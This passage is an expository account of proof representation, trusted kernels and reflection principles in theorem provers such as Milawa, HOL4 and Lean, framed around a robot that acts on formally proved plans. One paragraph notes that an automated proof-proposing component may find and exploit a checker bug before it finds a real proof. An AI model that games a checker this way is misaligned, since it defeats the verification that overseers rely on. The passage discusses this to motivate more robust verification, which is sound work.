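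Dean's point about induction is the hardest to answer, since a person can evidently use a weak theory because she distrusts a stronger one. Brauer has the better case for local reflection over axioms that someone understands and does not doubt at all. All these arguments concern reasoners who take the axioms to be claims about numbers and have reasons for believing them. The robot on the table has only the proofs its checker accepts, and no further reasons that could support a reflection schema. The engineer who lets the robot act on what F proves is the one committed to the soundness of F, if anyone is.

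## How a logic represents proofs and checks them

The robot's engineer needs a checker that follows the rules of F exactly, and the observer has to describe that checker in her own logic before she can prove anything about the robot's beliefs. Both have to write out the relation Prf(p, x) in full. To do this, they need a way to store proofs as data and, for each rule of F, a clause that defines when a step is legal.

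### Proofs as lists and trees

Let A be "the plan keeps the robot on squares 1 to 4" and let B be "the robot never leaves the table". Suppose A and A → B are axioms of F and modus ponens is one of its rules. Then B has a three-line proof. Each line stores a formula, the name of a rule, and the numbers of any lines the rule uses.

| Line | Formula | Rule | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | axiom | |
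| 2 | A → B | axiom | |
| 3 | B | modus ponens | 1, 2 |

The formulas are data too. A → B is a tree whose top node has the label "implies", with A as its left branch and B as its right branch. For this proof the checker needs only two clauses:

- A line marked "axiom" is legal if its formula is on F's list of axioms.
- A line marked "modus ponens" that uses lines i and j is legal if both are earlier lines, line j has "implies" at the top, its left branch is the formula on line i, and its right branch is the formula on the new line.

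The checker finds the formulas of lines 1 and 2 on the list of axioms. For line 3, it confirms that lines 1 and 2 come earlier, that line 2 is an implication, that its left branch matches line 1, and that its right branch matches line 3. It then accepts the list as a proof of the last formula, B. If line 3 cited the same lines in the opposite order, the checker would reject it, because A is not an implication. Cited lines must come earlier because otherwise a line could cite itself, and any formula C would follow from C → C and C.

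Gödel encoded proofs as numbers. One way is to use the codes of a proof's lines as the exponents of successive primes. In the toy system E, where even(n) has code 2n, the proof even(0), even(2), even(4) has the codes 0, 4 and 8. Adding 1 to each code, so that a code of 0 still produces a prime factor, gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5⁹ = 949,218,750. A program checks the proof by factoring this number to recover 0, 4 and 8. It then confirms that 0 is the code of an axiom and that each later code is 4 more than an earlier one, since E's rule always adds 4 to the code.

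Numbers like this soon become enormous, so theorem provers store proofs as lists or trees. One example is Milawa, which Jared Davis wrote in the programming language Lisp. Each step of a Milawa proof contains the name of a rule, a conclusion, the subproofs that establish the rule's premises, and any extra information the rule needs (Davis and Myreen, 2015, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*). In this format, our example would be a tree with B at the root and the two axioms as its subproofs. Milawa's checker has a small function for each rule and calls the appropriate one at every node. These functions are both Lisp programs and definitions in Milawa's logic, so the computer can run the checker and Milawa can prove theorems about it.

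A logic can also describe provability without storing proofs, by defining the provable formulas as the smallest collection that contains the axioms and is closed under the rules. This definition supports induction, which most soundness proofs use. To show that all provable formulas have some property, one shows that the axioms have it and that each rule's conclusion has it whenever its premises do.

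### Three ways to add proofs to a theory

Adding proofs to a theory as axioms can mean three different things. The important question about each is whether it is conservative, meaning that the extended theory proves no new sentences in the original theory's language.

**Describing proofs.** The observer can add a new symbol, Proof, with the clauses above as its axioms. If her logic has arithmetic, she could already define this relation, so the addition is conservative. She can then derive that the three-line list is a proof of B in F, but not B itself. She might also add "F proves φ" as an axiom because the robot has reported a proof. If the robot has one, this addition is also conservative, because her logic could already prove that F proves φ. If the report is wrong, she has added a false axiom and may never notice, because her theory can remain consistent, as the system T did.

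**Storing results and definitions.** When Milawa accepts a proof, it adds the theorem to a list, and later proofs can cite it in a single step. This is conservative, because one can replace the citation with the original proof. A definition such as double(x) = x + x is conservative too, because one can replace the new symbol with its definition wherever it occurs. But a recursive definition can contradict existing theorems. Davis and Myreen give the example of f(x) = 1 + f(x), which contradicts Milawa's theorem that no a equals 1 + a. Milawa therefore accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the computation always terminates.

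**Adding reflection.** By Löb's theorem, adding □φ → φ adds strength unless F already proves φ. Reflection for one specific proof adds nothing.

| Addition to F | New theorems in F's language |
|---|---|
| Clauses that describe proofs | None |
| A theorem with a checked proof | None |
| An explicit definition, such as double(x) = x + x | None |
| The rule "from □φ, infer φ" | None if F is sound |
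| The axiom □φ → φ, for an unproved φ | At least this axiom |

*The Semantics of Reflected Proof* (1990), by Stuart Allen, Robert Constable, Douglas Howe and William Aitken, describes the reflection rule in Nuprl, a theorem prover from Cornell University. The rule assigns each proof a level, and someone who has proved that a proof of φ exists at one level may conclude φ at a higher level. The levels prevent a proof from appealing to provability at its own level. Allen and his colleagues showed that any proof using the rule can be rewritten without it. The rule can therefore make proofs shorter, but it does not provide the implication □φ → φ for an unproved φ, so it does not conflict with Löb's theorem.

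### Small trusted kernels

Proofs that state every step can be extremely long, and the programs that find them are complicated and often faulty. Many theorem provers therefore separate finding proofs from checking them, as the robot does. Some write each proof to a file for a separate checking program.

LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and others developed in the 1970s, introduced a way to do without the file. It has a data type called thm, for theorems, and the programming language's type system ensures that only the functions for the rules of inference can create values of this type. To derive B, a program passes the theorems A and A → B to the modus ponens function, which makes the comparisons described above and either returns B as a new theorem or stops with an error. A faulty search program may run forever or prove something useless, but it cannot produce a theorem that the rules don't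 allow. The prover can discard the steps of a proof as soon as it has the result.

The part of the program that defines thm and its functions is the kernel. HOL Light, a prover for higher-order logic in this tradition, has a kernel of only about 400 lines, according to Davis and Myreen. But a kernel also depends on the software that runs the language it is written in, which they estimate typically has 15 to 50 megabytes of source code. With most provers, people simply assume that this code works.

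### Higher-order logic inside higher-order logic

Higher-order logic, or HOL, allows quantification over functions and predicates as well as individual objects. Each term has a type, such as "truth value" or "function from numbers to numbers". In 2006, John Harrison, who wrote the prover HOL Light, used HOL to prove that HOL Light's rules are sound, but he left out the rules for definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added those rules and a verified implementation of the kernel in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They worked in another prover, HOL4, so their outer logic is the HOL that HOL4 implements, and their inner logic is a copy of HOL described as data.

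Terms of the inner logic are trees with four kinds of node: variables, constants, applications of a function to an argument, and abstractions, which build functions. The inner logic derives sequents, which have the form

(thy, h) |- c.

Here c is the conclusion, h is a list of hypotheses, and thy is a theory, which consists of some axioms and a list of the available types and constants. One of the ten rules of inference lets us infer q from p = q and p, under the combined hypotheses of both premises. In HOL this rule works much like modus ponens, since "p = q" between truth values means "p if and only if q".

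Mathematicians constantly add definitions, so the theory must be able to grow. Kumar and colleagues describe the theory's history as a context, which is a list of updates, each of one of five kinds.

| Update | What it adds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New type | A type with no stated properties | An unused name |
| New constant | A constant with no stated properties | An unused name and a valid type |
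| Type definition | A type that matches the objects satisfying some predicate | Unused names and a theorem that some object satisfies the predicate |
| Constant specification | Constants with a stated property | Unused names and a theorem that some given terms have the property |
| New axiom | Any sentence | Only that the sentence is well formed |

Every HOL type must have at least one member, so to define a type of even numbers, for example, one proves that 0 is even. To introduce a constant c with the property c > 5, one can prove that 6 > 5. The theory then contains c > 5 but not c = 6, so later proofs cannot depend on the choice of 6.

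**The soundness theorem.** To state that the inner logic is sound, one needs to define what its sentences mean. Each type stands for a non-empty set and each term for a member of the set that its type stands for. The type of truth values stands for a set with two members, and a function type for the set of all functions from one set to another. A model of a theory is an interpretation of its types and constants that makes its axioms true. A sequent is valid, written (thy, h) |= c, if c is true in every model of thy whenever all the hypotheses are true. The main theorem is

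if (thy, h) |- c, then (thy, h) |= c.

The proof is by induction on derivations, with a case for each rule. For the rule above, p = q and p are both true by the induction hypothesis, so p and q have the same truth value and q is true. Most of the work goes into less interesting matters, such as showing that substituting a term for a variable does not accidentally change the meaning of a formula.

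This theorem is about a fixed theory, and if that theory has no models, every statement is trivially true in all of them. Kumar and colleagues therefore also prove, for four of the five kinds of update, that any model of the old theory can be extended to a model of the new one without changing the meaning of any old symbol. This doesn't hold in general for the fifth kind, adding an axiom, because someone could add "false". So they deal individually with the three axioms that HOL Light's standard library asserts. The axiom of extensionality implies that functions with the same values are equal. The axiom of choice provides an operator that picks an object satisfying a given predicate, if there is one. In *HOL with Definitions*, an earlier version of the work, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues state the axiom of infinity as the claim that some function from individuals to individuals is one-to-one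 but not onto, which is possible only if there are infinitely many individuals.

**The set-theoretic assumption.** All of this needs a universe of sets, which Kumar and colleagues assume rather than construct. They assume a membership relation that satisfies most of Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory, and they assume an infinite set only where they need one. If no infinite set is needed, HOL can construct the universe from the natural numbers. Each number stands for a set, and n is a member of m if the digit for 2ⁿ in the binary form of m is 1. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, so it stands for the set {0, 1, 3}. Every number has finitely many binary digits, so every set in this universe is finite. HOL can therefore prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

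The result for the full logic is only conditional. If there is a universe of this kind that contains an infinite set, then HOL Light's axioms are consistent, and they remain so whatever definitions one adds. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that such a universe exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. The theorem includes this assumption as a hypothesis, so stating it in HOL4 requires no new axiom.

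The soundness theorem says that if the inner logic proves the quotation of φ, then the quotation of φ is true in every model. This is not yet a reflection principle, because the observer needs to conclude φ itself. To close this gap, Fallenstein and Kumar built a model that matches the outer logic, which involves replaying the relevant outer definitions one by one as updates inside the model.

### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

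Milawa has a small kernel and a command, "switch", that replaces the proof checker with one the user has defined. The kernel allows the switch only if the checker currently in use accepts a proof of what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim: for every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then the original checker accepts some p as a proof of φ.

The fidelity claim amounts to "if φ is provable by the new checker, then φ is provable by the old one". Both sides of this implication are about provability, unlike those of □φ → φ, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle to proving it. When the new checker accepts a proof of φ, the kernel adds φ to its list of theorems, which is a step from "φ is provable" to φ. But the kernel's program performs this step, and no axiom of Milawa's logic states that it is valid. In effect, this is the reflection rule again, and it is safe as long as Milawa's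 logic is sound.

Milawa makes ten such switches. Its Level 1 checker accepts only the primitive rules, while its Level 11 checker accepts whole sequences of automated proof search as one step. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, including one that turns "A or B" into "B or A" in one step instead of several primitive ones. Even this modest extension needed 4,188 theorems, whose proofs took up 1.7 gigabytes.

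The higher levels make proofs much smaller and faster to check. Davis and Myreen tried to prove the same moderately difficult theorem at every level. At Level 1, they allocated more than 25 gigabytes of memory and still could not construct the proof. At Level 2, the proof had 8.3 billion nodes and took almost nine hours to check. At Level 11, it had 27 million nodes and took less than three minutes.

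They also verified the system below the kernel. The kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp and runs on Jitawa, a purpose-built Lisp system of about 8,200 machine instructions. Using HOL4, they proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel implements this logic, and that Jitawa executes the kernel correctly on a model of an x86 processor. They combined these results into a single theorem that Milawa, whatever input it receives, either stops with an error message or reports only true formulas. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, but Milawa completes all of its switches without one. Myreen (2019), in *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification*, reports that this takes 128 hours on Jitawa, compared with 16 on a standard Lisp system.

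The soundness proof needs no set-theoretic assumption like the one for HOL, because Milawa's logic is much weaker than HOL. The proof is an example of a stronger system proving reflection for a weaker one. The whole project took about four person-years. It revealed no soundness bugs, only two minor mistakes that careful readers of both the code and Davis's dissertation had missed.

### Harrison's critique of reflection

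In *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995), Harrison questioned whether theorem provers need reflection. He distinguished reflection principles that make a logic stronger, such as Feferman's, from computational reflection, the kind Milawa uses, which only makes deduction more efficient. He argued that nobody had shown that the LCF approach was too slow for realistic proofs, or that computational reflection was useful in practice. An LCF prover can use any algorithm to search for a proof, because only the resulting primitive steps have to go through the kernel.

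Milawa's figures are weaker evidence against Harrison's scepticism about the usefulness of reflection than they may seem, because Milawa needs reflection more than an LCF prover does. Davis and Myreen point out that Milawa has to keep every proof as a complete object, whereas an LCF prover can throw steps away, and that proofs in higher-order logic are likely to be much shorter to begin with. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem, completed in 2005 in the prover Coq, is a better counterexample. It relies on proving a program correct and then running the program inside the logic to handle hundreds of cases. Harrison's scepticism now seems too strong, although HOL Light has done very well without reflection.

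Apart from any gain in speed, an agent may need reflection to reason about proofs it hasn't seen. The observer may know that the robot will act only on proofs, without knowing which proofs it will find. An LCF kernel cannot help her because there is no proof yet for it to check.

### Verified checkers and recent kernel bugs

Several projects have since verified checkers for widely used provers. Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light with a soundness proof that extends down to its machine code. In the MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq), Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues formalised a large part of the logic of Rocq (formerly Coq) in Rocq itself and verified a checker for it. They had to assume that computations in this logic always terminate. Rocq cannot prove this about its own logic, for the same reason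 that HOL cannot prove that a suitable universe of sets exists.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete proof checker for Lean, another popular prover. The checker handles all of Lean's main mathematical library and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel, which is written in C++. It is itself written in Lean, so one can prove theorems about it in Lean, and Carneiro reported first steps towards verifying it.

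Lean's official kernel is unverified, and a series of soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, were found in 2026. Release notes from Lean (2026) dated 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already do damage in simpler ways.

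The next bug was worse. On 25 July, a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, appeared online, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. According to the developers' account, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" on 28 July, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

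Many users guard against such bugs by running a second, independent checker. One of these, nanoda, did not have the same bug. But according to Lean's release notes, it had an unrelated one, and a single false proof could exploit both. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda had accepted the false disproof, and that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other provers too. In September, Lean fixed three more kernel soundness issues, all found through adversarial testing with AI.

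Code outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking an implausibly short proof of the theorem as correct. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a text string.

A close parallel to the robot is the Linux operating system, which runs small programs called eBPF programs in its core if it can establish that they are safe. In a system called BCF, whoever loads such a program can supply a proof, which a checker inside Linux examines. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified replacement for that checker. A failed attempt to prove one of Keel's lemmas revealed a bug in BCF's checker, which then accepted forged proofs that Keel rejected. BCF's checker had also left 7.2 per cent of the proof steps in BCF's own evaluation unchecked.

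These cases weaken a common argument for small kernels, that a bug is unlikely to matter because an honest mistake would have to trigger it by accident. The argument is reasonable for human mathematicians, but an automated system that searches for anything the checker will accept, such as the robot's proof-proposing component, may find a bug before it finds a proof, particularly if the statement is false and has no proof.

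### What still needs trust

The claim that this kernel never accepts a proof of "false" has the form "every number passes this test", because each candidate proof can be coded as a number. Logicians call claims of this form Π₁. A single accepted proof of "false" refutes the claim, as happened with Lean, but no amount of testing can establish it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three ways to support it: using an independent checker, proving the kernel correct in a further theory, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to check. Each helps, but nanoda shows how an independent checker can fail, and Milawa's two overlooked mistakes show how people can miss errors even in a small kernel. A correctness proof is only as reliable as the further theory and the prover that checked it.

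Davis and Myreen acknowledge several possible errors that their theorem does not rule out. HOL4 or the software that runs it may have a bug. A real processor may differ from their model of it, and the operating system may fail to protect Milawa's memory or handle its input and output correctly. Their definition of truth for Milawa's logic may also contain a mistake, in which case the theorem would be correct but would not mean what they intended.

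Mistakes of this last kind can affect any formal proof. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consists of 175,187 machine-written Lean files. Definitions used only in intermediate steps cannot make a false theorem provable, however misleading their names are. A critic who noticed that a predicate supposed to express a geometric condition was defined as "true" was therefore wrong to conclude from this that the files proved nothing of interest. Readers need to check the final statement, the definitions that occur in it, and the axioms on which the proof relies. For the robot, this means checking that B expresses that the robot stays on the table, and that the axioms give the table's true width.

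Kumar and colleagues suggest running the correctness proof of their kernel through the kernel itself. They think this would increase confidence but could not rule out unsoundness, because a broken kernel might accept an incorrect proof of its own correctness.

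## Building a reflection principle inside the HOL4 prover

Suppose that the robot's system F is HOL and that the observer works in the prover HOL4. She wants a theorem of the form

if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ,

where ⌜φ⌝ is a syntax tree and φ is an ordinary sentence of outer HOL. The soundness theorem gets her only as far as the truth of ⌜φ⌝ in every model of the inner theory.

Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a sentence φ, constructs a particular model called the reflective model, and proves in HOL4 that ⌜φ⌝ is true in this model exactly when φ holds.

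Their example uses a relation Safe between two numbers, which could be any relation. As a simple case, they let Safe t v mean v ≠ Suc t, where Suc is the successor function. The sentence "for all t, Safe t 0" then means that 0 is not the successor of any number, which is true. In the syntax tree of this sentence, "Safe" and "num" (the type of natural numbers) are only strings. A model may interpret "num" as a set whose members look nothing like numbers, so we need a proof to connect the sentence's truth in the model with a fact about numbers.

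### Representing outer objects as sets

The universe of sets is a type of outer HOL, written µ, and each member of µ is a set. Kumar and his colleagues had already defined a function, termsem, that gives the value of any inner term as a member of µ. Fallenstein and Kumar added a function called to_inner, which sends an outer object to the member of µ that represents it. They wanted the following equation to hold for each term tm:

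termsem ⌜tm⌝ = to_inner tm.

In other words, evaluating the quoted term in the model should give the set that represents the term's outer value.

For each type, to_inner must be a bijection between the objects of that type and the members of some set in µ. It doesn't matter which set represents a particular object, such as the number 3, as long as this condition holds. For numbers, the condition means that there is a set N in µ such that different numbers have different representatives in N and every member of N represents a number. If 3 and 5 had the same representative, "3 = 5" would be true in the model. If N had an extra member that represented no number, a sentence beginning "there is a number such that" might be true in the model only because of that member. The representatives have to form a set in µ because the semantics of HOL interprets every type as such a set.

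Fallenstein and Kumar define to_inner with HOL's choice operator, which picks an arbitrary map of this kind if one exists. Using to_inner at a given type therefore requires first proving or assuming that such a map exists.

No set in µ can be matched one to one with µ itself. Every subset of a set x in µ is also a member of µ, and by Cantor's theorem x has more subsets than members, so µ has more members than x. This is why the method works only for sentences that do not mention µ.

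**Tags for types.** HOL's polymorphic constants have an instance at every type. The choice operator, for example, can pick an arbitrary number, say 3, and an arbitrary integer, say −7. A model's interpretation of each instance can depend only on the constant's name and the sets that the relevant types stand for. If numbers and integers had the same set of representatives, the choice operator would have to pick the same representative for both types, although 3 and −7 might have different representatives in that set. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore attach a type tag to every representative, so that different types always have different sets.

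**Truth values and functions.** The semantics of HOL already determines which sets these types stand for. An arbitrary bijection might represent Suc by a set that is not a function, and the model could not apply it to anything. These types therefore have their own maps. A truth value goes to True or False, the two members of the set that the semantics prescribes. A function f from type A to type B goes to the set-theoretic function

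x ↦ to_inner (f (to_inner⁻¹ x)),

where x ranges over the representatives of objects of type A. To apply the representative of Suc to the representative of 3, one recovers the number 3, applies Suc to get 4, and takes the representative of 4. Recovering 3 is possible because a bijection has an inverse.

### The certificate theorem for Suc x

HOL cannot express "for every term tm, termsem ⌜tm⌝ = to_inner tm" as a single theorem, because tm would have to be a syntax tree on the left and the object that the tree describes on the right. The local reflection schema consists of a separate sentence for each φ for the same reason. Fallenstein and Kumar's program, written in the programming language ML, therefore proves a separate certificate theorem for each term it receives. Nobody has to trust the program, because HOL4's kernel checks every step.

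For the term Suc x, the certificate theorem has the conclusion

termsem ⌜Suc x⌝ = to_inner (Suc x).

The value of ⌜Suc x⌝ depends on the universe of sets, the signature that lists the available types and constants, the interpretation that gives their meanings, and the valuation that gives the values of variables. The theorem has five kinds of assumption.

| Kind of assumption | What it amounts to for Suc x |
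|---|---|
| General conditions | The membership relation on µ satisfies the axioms of set theory, and the signature and interpretation are well formed. |
| Base types | On numbers, to_inner is a bijection onto a set in µ. |
| Signature | "num" is a type without arguments, and "Suc" is a constant of type num → num. |
| Interpretation | "num" stands for the set of representatives of numbers, and "Suc" for the representative of Suc. |
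| Valuation | The inner variable "x" has the value to_inner x. |

A base type here is a type variable or any type other than truth values and functions. Truth values and functions need no separate assumption, since Fallenstein and Kumar proved that the special maps for these types are bijections of the required kind.

The program assembles the theorem from the smallest subterms upwards:

1. For the variable x, termsem looks up its value in the valuation. The program adds the valuation assumption and obtains termsem ⌜x⌝ = to_inner x.
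2. For the constant Suc, termsem looks up its meaning in the interpretation. The program adds the assumptions about "Suc" and "num", and finds that termsem ⌜Suc⌝ is the representative of Suc.
3. To combine these results, the program uses a general theorem about applying functions. If termsem ⌜f⌝ represents f and termsem ⌜a⌝ represents a, then termsem ⌜f a⌝ represents f(a).

The general theorem holds because termsem evaluates ⌜f a⌝ by applying the value of ⌜f⌝ to the value of ⌜a⌝. With the map for functions given above, the result is

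to_inner (f (to_inner⁻¹ (to_inner a))) = to_inner (f a).

For Suc (Suc x), the program would use the general theorem again, with Suc x in place of a.

Whole sentences work in the same way, because in HOL a sentence is a term whose value is a truth value. "For all" is an ordinary constant that applies to a function. The sentence "for all t, Safe t 0" applies it to the function that takes t to the truth value of Safe t 0. To handle this function, the program uses a similar recursion on types to find the set that the inner variable "t" ranges over. This set is N, and each of its members represents some number t. At that member, the inner function has the value True if Safe t 0 holds and False otherwise. The quoted sentence is therefore true in the model exactly when Safe t 0 holds for every number t.

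Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens had earlier used much the same method to translate HOL functions into programs in CakeML, a language with a formal semantics. Their translator also builds certificate theorems bottom-up, but those theorems relate a function to a program, while Fallenstein and Kumar's relate a term to its own quotation.

### Building the model by replaying definitions

A certificate theorem is useful only if there is a model that satisfies its assumptions. To construct one, the program needs a list of the definitions φ depends on. HOL4 does not normally keep such a list explicitly, so the user has to supply it with the help of some tools. If φ is "for all t, Safe t 0", the list includes the definitions of the logical symbols, the natural numbers, Suc and Safe. The list becomes the inner context, and its signature satisfies the signature assumptions.

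The program starts from a model of HOL's basic types, constants and axioms, which Kumar and colleagues had shown to exist if there is a suitable universe of sets. It then adjusts this model for each definition on the list, so that each new type or constant has the meaning the certificate theorem requires. For example, it makes "Safe" stand for the representative of the outer relation Safe.

An adjustment of this kind could stop the model from being a model. The definition of Safe adds the axiom Safe t v ↔ v ≠ Suc t to the inner theory, and the adjusted interpretation has to make this axiom true. The program checks this by proving another certificate theorem, that the quoted axiom is true in the adjusted interpretation if the corresponding outer sentence holds. The outer sentence holds because it is the definition of Safe in HOL4.

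The method also works for constants that are only partially specified, such as the previous section's constant c, about which we know only that c > 5. The original model might interpret c as 6. HOL4 cannot determine the value of the outer c, but that value still has a representative, to_inner c. The program interprets the inner c as this representative, and the axiom c > 5 is true in the model because the outer c is greater than 5.

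Fallenstein and Kumar do not support user-added axioms, because an arbitrary axiom may be false in every model. If the robot's theory contains the axiom "the table is four squares wide", the observer cannot replay that axiom. She could instead define a simulated table that is four squares wide, or make the width a premise of φ. Any mistake about the real table would then be in a definition or premise she can inspect, though the proof would not reveal it.

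The program must also justify the assumption that to_inner is a bijection of the right kind at each base type. HOL defines every new type by a predicate on an earlier type. The natural numbers, for example, correspond to some of the individuals, whose type is the one basic type that HOL assumes to be infinite. If the representatives of the individuals form a set, then so do those of the numbers, since one can select the representatives that satisfy the predicate. The program traces each defined type back until the only assumptions left are one about the individuals and one about each type variable in φ.

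According to MIRI, HOL's polymorphism caused the most important difficulty that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious. The constant for the length of a list, for example, has separate instances for lists of numbers, lists of truth values, lists of lists of numbers, and so on without end. The program cannot adjust the model separately for every instance, so it adjusts it only for the finitely many that matter for the given φ and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The tags distinguish these instances.

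The choice operator needs extra care because it belongs to the basic context, not to a later definition that the program could replay. If the outer operator picks 9 as its arbitrary number greater than 5, the inner operator must pick the representative of 9. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore strengthened the earlier existence proof to show that, for any finite set of such constraints, some model of the basic context satisfies them all. They also changed this model so that the inner individuals are the representatives of the outer ones.

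Finally, the program chooses a valuation that gives every free variable of φ the right value. "For all t, Safe t 0" has no free variables, so any valuation will do. The ML code for all of this is about 1,800 lines long, and another 1,000 or so lines of HOL4 proofs establish the necessary facts about adjusted interpretations. This is a modest addition to the existing formalisation of HOL, which supplied the semantics and the soundness theorem.

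### Why the universe of sets has to be so large

The construction assumes that µ is a universe of sets, but HOL cannot prove that any type is large enough to be one. Harrison explains why in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. HOL has a type of individuals, a type of sets of individuals, a type of sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the one before. A universe for all of HOL has to be larger than all of them.

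Harrison therefore added an axiom to HOL for his own consistency proof. It asserts that there is a cardinal, or size of set, larger than that of the natural numbers and such that if a set is smaller than this cardinal, so is the set of all its subsets. Ordinary set theory proves that such cardinals exist, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom.

Fallenstein and Kumar assume instead that µ is strongly inaccessible. A strongly inaccessible cardinal has three properties:

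- It is uncountable, meaning that it is larger than the set of natural numbers.
- It is a strong limit, meaning that any smaller set also has a smaller power set.
- It is regular, meaning that if one takes fewer sets than the cardinal itself, each smaller than the cardinal, their union is smaller too.

The natural numbers are a strong limit and regular, since a finite set has only finitely many subsets and a finite union of finite sets is finite. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable cardinal with both properties, so it cannot be reached from smaller sets by taking power sets or unions of fewer sets, just as the natural numbers cannot be reached from finite sets. Harrison's axiom requires a cardinal that is uncountable and a strong limit, but not necessarily regular. The smallest such cardinal is the size of the union of the natural numbers, their power set, the power set of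 that, and so on. It is not regular, because this is a union of countably many smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

Fallenstein and Kumar turn a strongly inaccessible type µ into a universe of sets by using the fact that µ has exactly as many members as it has subsets smaller than itself. Each member of µ can therefore stand for a different one of these subsets, with none left out, and represent the set whose elements are the members of that subset. The previous section did the same with binary digits, where every natural number stood for a finite set of numbers. The three properties of µ then give the axioms that are hard to satisfy. Because µ is uncountable, some of these subsets are infinite, so there is an infinite set. Because µ is a strong limit, every set has a power set, and because it is regular, one can form unions.

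Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than a model of HOL requires. They chose it to build confidence in their formal version of the axioms of set theory, by deriving them from a notion that set theorists had studied for decades. Someone who doubts that strongly inaccessible cardinals exist can still keep the reflection principle by stopping one step earlier, at a version of the theorem that assumes only that the axioms of set theory hold for µ and that the individuals have representatives in it. ZFC can prove that such a universe exists.

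### From provability to truth

With the reflective model in place, the proof of the reflection principle is short. Let φ be "for all t, Safe t 0".

1. By the certificate theorem, the value of ⌜φ⌝ in the reflective model is True if φ holds and False if it does not.
2. Suppose that inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, using the definitions in the inner context.
3. By the soundness theorem, the value of ⌜φ⌝ is True in every model of these definitions, including the reflective model.
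4. So φ holds, because otherwise the value would be False.

This argument still assumes the axioms of set theory and a set of representatives for the individuals. Both follow if µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, since every smaller subset of µ then corresponds to a set. The final theorem is:

If µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, and inner HOL proves ⌜for all t, Safe t 0⌝, then Safe t 0 holds for all t.

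For each type variable in φ, the theorem has an additional assumption that the type the variable stands for is smaller than µ. If φ mentioned µ, one of these assumptions would be that µ is smaller than itself, so the theorem would still be true but could never be used.

**Uniform reflection.** Under the same assumptions about µ, Fallenstein and Kumar also prove:

For every v, if inner HOL proves ⌜for all t, Safe t v̇⌝, then for all t, Safe t v.

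As before, the dot means that the numeral for v goes inside the quotation marks. An outer function called quote produces these numerals. For example, it turns the number 2 into the syntax tree of Suc (Suc 0). Fallenstein and Kumar show that, in the model, the numeral for v always has the value to_inner v, so a single certificate theorem covers every v and the four steps above still work.

The robot's observer needs this form. Suppose each number v codes a plan, and Safe t v means "plan v keeps the robot on the table at step t". If the robot acts only on plans for which its checker has accepted a proof of safety in inner HOL, the observer can conclude that whatever plan it carries out is safe, without knowing which plan that will be or seeing the proof. With only the local form, she would need a separate theorem for each plan.

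### Reflection for false sentences

In Fallenstein and Kumar's simple example, where Safe t v means v ≠ Suc t, the sentence "for all t, Safe t 3" is false because 3 is the successor of 2. The uniform theorem still applies to it, giving the implication that if inner HOL proves that 3 is not the successor of any number, then 3 is not the successor of any number.

This is not a problem, because the theorem does not assert that inner HOL proves the false sentence. Deriving the sentence from the theorem would require a proof of it in inner HOL. For a false φ, "if φ is provable, then φ" is equivalent to "φ is not provable", so the theorem shows that no such proof exists, provided that µ is as large as the theorem assumes.

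The program shows that φ and ⌜φ⌝ have the same truth value without determining what that value is. It needs the definitions of the symbols in φ but no proof or refutation of φ. A program that worked only for true sentences would be of little use to the observer, because she would have to settle whether the robot's plan was safe before she could rely on the robot's proof.

By Löb's theorem, HOL could prove reflection for a false φ without further assumptions only if it also proved φ. The construction avoids this limit because outer HOL proves reflection for inner HOL only on the assumption that µ is strongly inaccessible, while proofs in inner HOL may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL and the definitions in the context. The observer is in the same position as when she adopted F₁ to reason about F.

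When φ is "false", the theorem is another conditional consistency proof for HOL, like the one in the previous section. If somebody found a proof of "false" in inner HOL, HOL4 could use the theorem to refute the assumption about µ.

An observer who wants to conclude φ outright must accept the assumption, for example by adding an axiom that there is a type of this size. If the axiom contradicted the rest of HOL, she could prove anything, including that the robot's plan was safe. The risk seems small because set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction. A wrong definition of Safe is a much more likely source of error, and proving the theorem does not rule it out.

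### Practical and logical limits

The program is slow for large theories because its running time grows faster than linearly with the number of definitions, as Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) reported in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. This hardly matters for Safe, but a proof about a robot may depend on the definitions of a whole simulated world, the robot's goals, and the reflection machinery. Kumar and Fallenstein had begun an alternative version that states as many of these definitions as possible as axioms.

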